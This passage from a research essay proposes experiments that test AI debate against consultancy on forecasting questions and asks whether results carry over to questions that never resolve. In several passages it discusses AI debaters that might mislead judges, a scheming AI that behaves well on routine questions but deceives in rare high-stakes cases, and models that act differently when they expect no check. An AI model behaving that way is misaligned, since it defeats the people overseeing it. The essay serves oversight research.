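Most of what a proper test needs already exists. Carro and colleagues provide a good template for experiments with human judges, although they used settled questions. Each person judged only one debate, so no judge's trust in the debaters depended on an earlier session. Judges recorded an answer and a confidence level before and after the debate. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the researchers presented every debate in both orders, so 100 pairs of statements produced 200 debates.

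Elasky and colleagues also had judges evaluate a proposed answer without hearing any argument about it. The forecasting equivalent is to show the judge the model's own probability and nothing else. This makes four conditions, with two judges in each for every question:

| Condition | What the judge sees after recording a first forecast | How the two sessions differ |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | Nothing new, but as much time as the other judges get | Different judges |
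| Forecast only | The debater model's own probability, without reasons | Different judges |
| Consultancy | One adviser | One argues YES, the other NO |
| Debate | Two debaters | The debaters swap sides |

If the debaters are copies of one model, swapping their sides only changes who speaks first, so the experimenter should swap the speaking order instead. With more judges, the experimenter could add a condition in which the adviser argues for its own forecast. This condition is closer to how people use AI because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

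The experiment would otherwise follow the basic procedure, with the safeguards already described and these additions:

- Choose questions about separate events, and give debaters and consultants the same saved file of evidence on each.
- Assign each judge at random to one question and one condition.
- Publish the planned analysis before the first question resolves.

Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with the right general belief about the topic. An experimenter can't do this on an unresolved question, but can check that judges in the four conditions started with similar forecasts on average, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

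### Debate against consultancy, and against nothing

The main comparison should be between the Brier scores of debate and consultancy verdicts on the same questions, because it isolates the effect of adding an opponent. The experimenter should score each verdict separately and then average the two scores in each condition. Averaging the two consultancy forecasts before scoring would combine the influence of the YES and NO consultants, much as a debate does, even though a judge in consultancy hears only one of them.

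For any two verdicts on one question,

average Brier score = (average verdict − *o*)² + (half the gap between the verdicts)²

where *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. The second term doesn't depend on the outcome, so the experimenter can calculate it on the day of the debate. In consultancy, it mostly measures how much the verdict depends on which side the adviser took.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and judges who hear no arguments say 40%. A YES consultant moves one judge to 80%, and a NO consultant leaves another at 40%. Judges in the two debates end at 65% and 55%.

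| Condition | Verdicts | Average Brier score if the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 40% and 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Consultancy | 80% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Debate | 65% and 55% | 0.1625 | 0.3625 | 0.2425 |

Debate beats consultancy by 0.0375 whether or not the event happens. The average verdict is 60% in both conditions, so the outcome affects both scores equally, and the whole difference comes from the gap between the verdicts. Real averages won't match exactly, and judges will also differ for reasons unrelated to the advisers. Still, when consultancy does badly mainly because advisers pull judges in opposite directions, an experimenter needs relatively few outcomes to show that debate does better.

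However, judges who ignored everything they heard would also beat consultancy on this measure if their first forecasts were reasonable, so debate should count as successful only if it also beats no debate. Noise in the outcomes makes that comparison much harder. In the example, debate's expected advantage over no debate is again 0.0375, but the experimenter would observe +0.1975 if the event happens and −0.2025 if it doesn't. Detecting the advantage with 80% power would take about 215 such questions. If the judges' forecasts without a debate were 10 points too low instead of 20, it would take about 1,340.

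With eight judges per question and each person judging only once, 215 questions require 1,720 people, somewhat more than Liu and colleagues recruited. At half an hour each, they would spend 860 hours judging. The larger version would need 10,720 sessions, which is realistic only with AI judges. It could run in the forecasting sandbox that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses, which gives every system the same market data, price history and search tool. Judges should also see the market price before they make their first forecast.

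If judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but only as well as with no debate, the opponent would have cancelled the adviser's influence without telling the judge anything useful about the event. That would matter to someone worried about manipulation, but it would be a poor reason to consult the debaters. If judges did better with debate than with no debate, but judges who saw only the model's probability did just as well, the arguments would have been unnecessary with this model. Showing only the probability works only while the model reports it honestly, so the experimenter should also run a version of Finnveden's red-team test, with a model that tries to mislead the judge.

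## From questions that resolve to questions that never do

Suppose the full experiment succeeds, and judges forecast better after debates than in any of the other conditions. Most people who want to use debate would still care more about other questions, such as whether a law is wise or a research strategy is sound. To apply the result to those questions, they would have to argue like this:

1. Debate improves judges' verdicts on questions that resolve.
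2. Debaters use similar kinds of argument on questions that never resolve.
3. Judges make similar mistakes on both.
4. Debaters behave similarly on both, even when they know that nobody will ever check the answer.
5. Debate therefore improves judges' verdicts on questions that never resolve.

The experiment supports only the first premise. The other three are about how similar the two sets of questions are, and each needs its own evidence.

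### One bill, two questions

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to cap rent increases at 5% a year. An experimenter could hold one debate on whether the bill will pass by June and another on whether it would be good policy.

In the debate about whether the bill will pass, the debaters argue about vote counts, the legislative calendar and how often similar bills pass. The outcome will be known by July, and a judge who learns nothing from the debaters can still forecast it reasonably well from the share of similar bills that passed.

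To decide whether the bill would be good policy, the judge has to work out what would happen to rents and construction with and without the cap, and how much each outcome matters. The legislature will either pass the bill or not, so nobody will ever see both futures. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that claims about what a policy would have done can never be objectively resolved.

Part of the policy question can be turned into a forecast, such as "If the bill passes, will permits for new homes fall by at least 10% within two years?" But the legislature may be more likely to pass a cap when the housing market is already in trouble, so permits might have fallen anyway. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock avoid this problem by having forecasters imagine that a policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. Legislators need this comparison, but no real event could ever be used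 to score forecasts of it.

Disagreements about values are even harder to score. The debaters might agree that the cap would save current tenants $100 a month and prevent the construction of 500 homes, yet disagree about the bill because one of them gives more weight to people who hope to move in. No event could prove either of them wrong, so a verdict of "70% likely to be good policy" doesn't mean the same thing as a 70% forecast.

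Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that people in policy debates often blur facts and values, and they suggest checking whether judgments change when the same policy is presented as the status quo. An experimenter could ask some judges whether to adopt the cap and others whether to repeal an identical cap in a similar state. If most judges in each group reject the change, and the cost of switching doesn't explain it, they are favouring whatever already exists. Debate might reduce that bias, which would be useful, but reducing it wouldn't show that the judges had reached the right answer.

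A debate could greatly improve the forecast of the bill's passage by revealing that the committee chair opposes it, but that fact is irrelevant to whether the cap is a good idea. Debates about permits in a nearby city that has just introduced a similar cap would be more useful, because the debaters would use the same arguments about landlords and builders that they would use about the bill. Experimenters should choose forecasting questions based on the arguments debaters would need to make, even if that means ignoring the most obvious question about a topic.

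Researchers have methods for finding near-term questions that bear on larger ones. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions about AI risk and to quantify how informative each question would be. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had earlier proposed an "evidence ratio" for comparing such questions:

evidence ratio ≈ (gap between the average long-run forecasts if the near-term event does and doesn't happen) / (typical disagreement among forecasters within each case)

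In their made-up example, forecasters give a 45% chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. They give such growth a 15% chance whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series, so the baseball question has a ratio of zero. The ratio measures forecasters' beliefs about the connection, which could all be mistaken.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

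The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some of the best evidence on whether near-term results carry over to the long run. Its participants, roughly half superforecasters and half subject experts, answered 172 questions, some about AI benchmarks or green technology over the next two years and others about whether humanity would survive until 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, participants deliberated in four stages designed to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

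Nobody assigned sides and there was no separate judge, so this wasn't AI debate. But it did ask people who disagreed sharply to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Participants who commented on the announcement offered practical reasons, including slow comment threads and loyalty to teams. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The format may therefore partly explain the lack of persuasion.

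After the first 38 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the people who had forecast the near term well leaned towards either side on the long term. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives correlations close to zero between near-term accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk, none of them statistically significant.

Neither group had a clear lead in near-term accuracy either. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI systems later made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. The experts did worse on technology that captures carbon dioxide from the air. Their median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Anyone who trusts the experts about extinction because they were less wrong about AI would have to explain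 why their carbon capture forecasts shouldn't count against them.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose skill explains a quarter of the variation in near-term scores and luck explains the rest, which is plausible with only 38 questions. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and would fall short of significance about half the time. The correlation could also be zero if the true risk lay in the middle of the range of estimates and the best forecasters clustered around it.

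Even a precise result would be about forecasters rather than debate protocols. Someone who forecasts AI benchmarks well may have no special insight into 2100, while a debate that exposes bad arguments might improve forecasts of both. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so the tournament can't show whether persuasion made them better. The institute plans to compare forecasters' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will eventually provide more direct evidence of skill.

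A follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates that one of the best questions they found would close the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point.

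That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle long-range disputes with near-term outcomes. It is less discouraging for a test of debate, which needs near-term questions that require similar reasoning but doesn't need their answers to settle the larger dispute. The participants also agreed much more closely on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. How much people seem to disagree can therefore depend heavily on the outcome and deadline in the question.

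### Mistakes that short deadlines hide

On the resolved questions, individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Expecting the status quo to continue can produce accurate short-term forecasts and badly wrong long-term ones. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within three months is about 0.5%, so a judge who says "nothing will change" will nearly always be right. Over 75 years the chance is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or about 78%. If debate improved three-month forecasts mainly by making judges expect the status quo to continue, it could make their 75-year forecasts worse.

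On long-range questions, judges can also make mistakes that ordinary forecasting questions would never reveal. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Testing a debate protocol on events with a 30% or 60% chance would not show whether debaters can correct this error. The cause may be the tiny probabilities rather than the distant date, so experimenters could look for the same error on very unlikely events that resolve within months.

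Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The tournament's report also found surprisingly high agreement between the most and least worried forecasters on 45 shorter-run indicators. The source of their disagreement mostly didn't affect their near-term forecasts, so correcting those forecasts might not fix the underlying error.

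### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Researchers have scored a few forecasts over much longer periods. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose rare events, such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or a national border moving, to give forecasters a fair chance. They argue that predictability tends to decline with time, at varying rates.

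Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting border changes. Expert debaters might likewise help a judge on one long-range topic but not another. Because a debate protocol's benefit may fade at different rates on different topics, an experimenter should measure judge lift on several topics at several forecast horizons. If lift falls from 0.04 at one month to 0.01 at two years, the experimenter would have little reason to expect much benefit at 25 years.

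*How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn from past forecasting exercises because forecasters had often been too vague and had rarely stated their confidence in numbers. Open Philanthropy also warns that agencies may stop reliably measuring a quantity before a long-range forecast of it comes due. Some questions that experimenters expect to score in 2050 may therefore never resolve.

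Finnveden suggests getting long-range results sooner by training a capable model without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Two copies of a model whose training data ended in 1996 could debate what the world would look like in 2021 before a judge model with the same cutoff, and the experimenter could score the verdict immediately. The longest versions would need a lot of synthetic data, and the models that produced it could leak knowledge of later events. Such a test would help with long-range questions that have an outcome, but not with questions of value.

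### Debaters who expect a check

People seem to become less careful when nobody will check their forecasts for a long time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters made stronger, more theory-driven predictions when feedback was delayed, especially "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants in their tournament may similarly have searched for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassment receded. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as honest disagreement about what distant evidence means.

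Defenders of debate reasonably reply that an opponent can expose a false claim the same day, whether or not the question ever resolves, so honesty depends on the opponent and the judge rather than on the outcome. This reply works for a claim the opponent can check, such as what a study of rent caps found, but it is less convincing for a claim that future generations would resent the bill, because the opponent has nothing to check it against.

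AI debaters may also be able to tell questions that will resolve from questions that never will. A forecasting question has a deadline, a named source and detailed resolution rules, and a model trained on outcomes could learn to be careful whenever it sees them. Finnveden argues that if red-team tests show AI advisers misleading people about medium-range forecasts, people should probably assume a scheming AI could also mislead them about short-term ones, in high-stakes situations that are recognizably rare. Good behaviour on thousands of routine questions wouldn't rule that out.

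Experimenters could test part of this without waiting for outcomes. They would hold debates on the same questions, tell half the debaters that the result will be scored and the other half that nobody will ever check it, and count false claims about present facts. More false claims from the second group would be strong evidence that debaters behave differently when they expect no check. Equal numbers would be weaker evidence that they behave the same, because a model might not believe the instructions.

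### Ruling a protocol out

Success on forecasts doesn't guarantee that a protocol will work on questions that never resolve, because the two kinds of question differ in so many ways. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out that a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a protocol can succeed for reasons that don't carry over, such as a bias towards the status quo that helps on forecasts.

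Failure on forecasting questions may be more informative than success. If debate doesn't help judges when the wording is precise, base rates are available and everyone expects the answer to be checked, it would be odd to trust it on questions that never resolve, which lack all of those advantages.

This reply also depends on the two kinds of question being similar. If they are so different that a protocol's success on forecasts doesn't carry over, its failure may not either, unless forecasting is the easier task in the ways that matter. That is plausible for the rent cap, where the judge faces the same disputes about evidence plus a dispute about values. It is much less plausible for whether a program contains a backdoor. A debater may know the answer to that question, so a protocol could fail on forecasts and still work there. Finnveden expects that results may differ between technical questions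 like that and politically charged ones, such as what would follow from a deal between the US and China over AI.

Debate can also fail a forecasting test because of the experiment rather than the protocol. If the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't, even an excellent protocol has no information to convey. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that debate helps on policy questions. The table uses invented chances of passing to show how a forecasting test should change that belief.

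| Do the debaters forecast better than the judge? | Chance of passing if debate helps on policy | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| No | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

When the debaters have an advantage, failure lowers the belief by 30 points, while success raises it by only 10. Without that advantage, failure lowers it by 3 points, because the protocol would probably have failed either way. To rule out a protocol, an experimenter therefore has to show that the debaters' own forecasts were clearly better than the judge's initial forecasts, and that the test had enough resolved questions to detect a useful gain.
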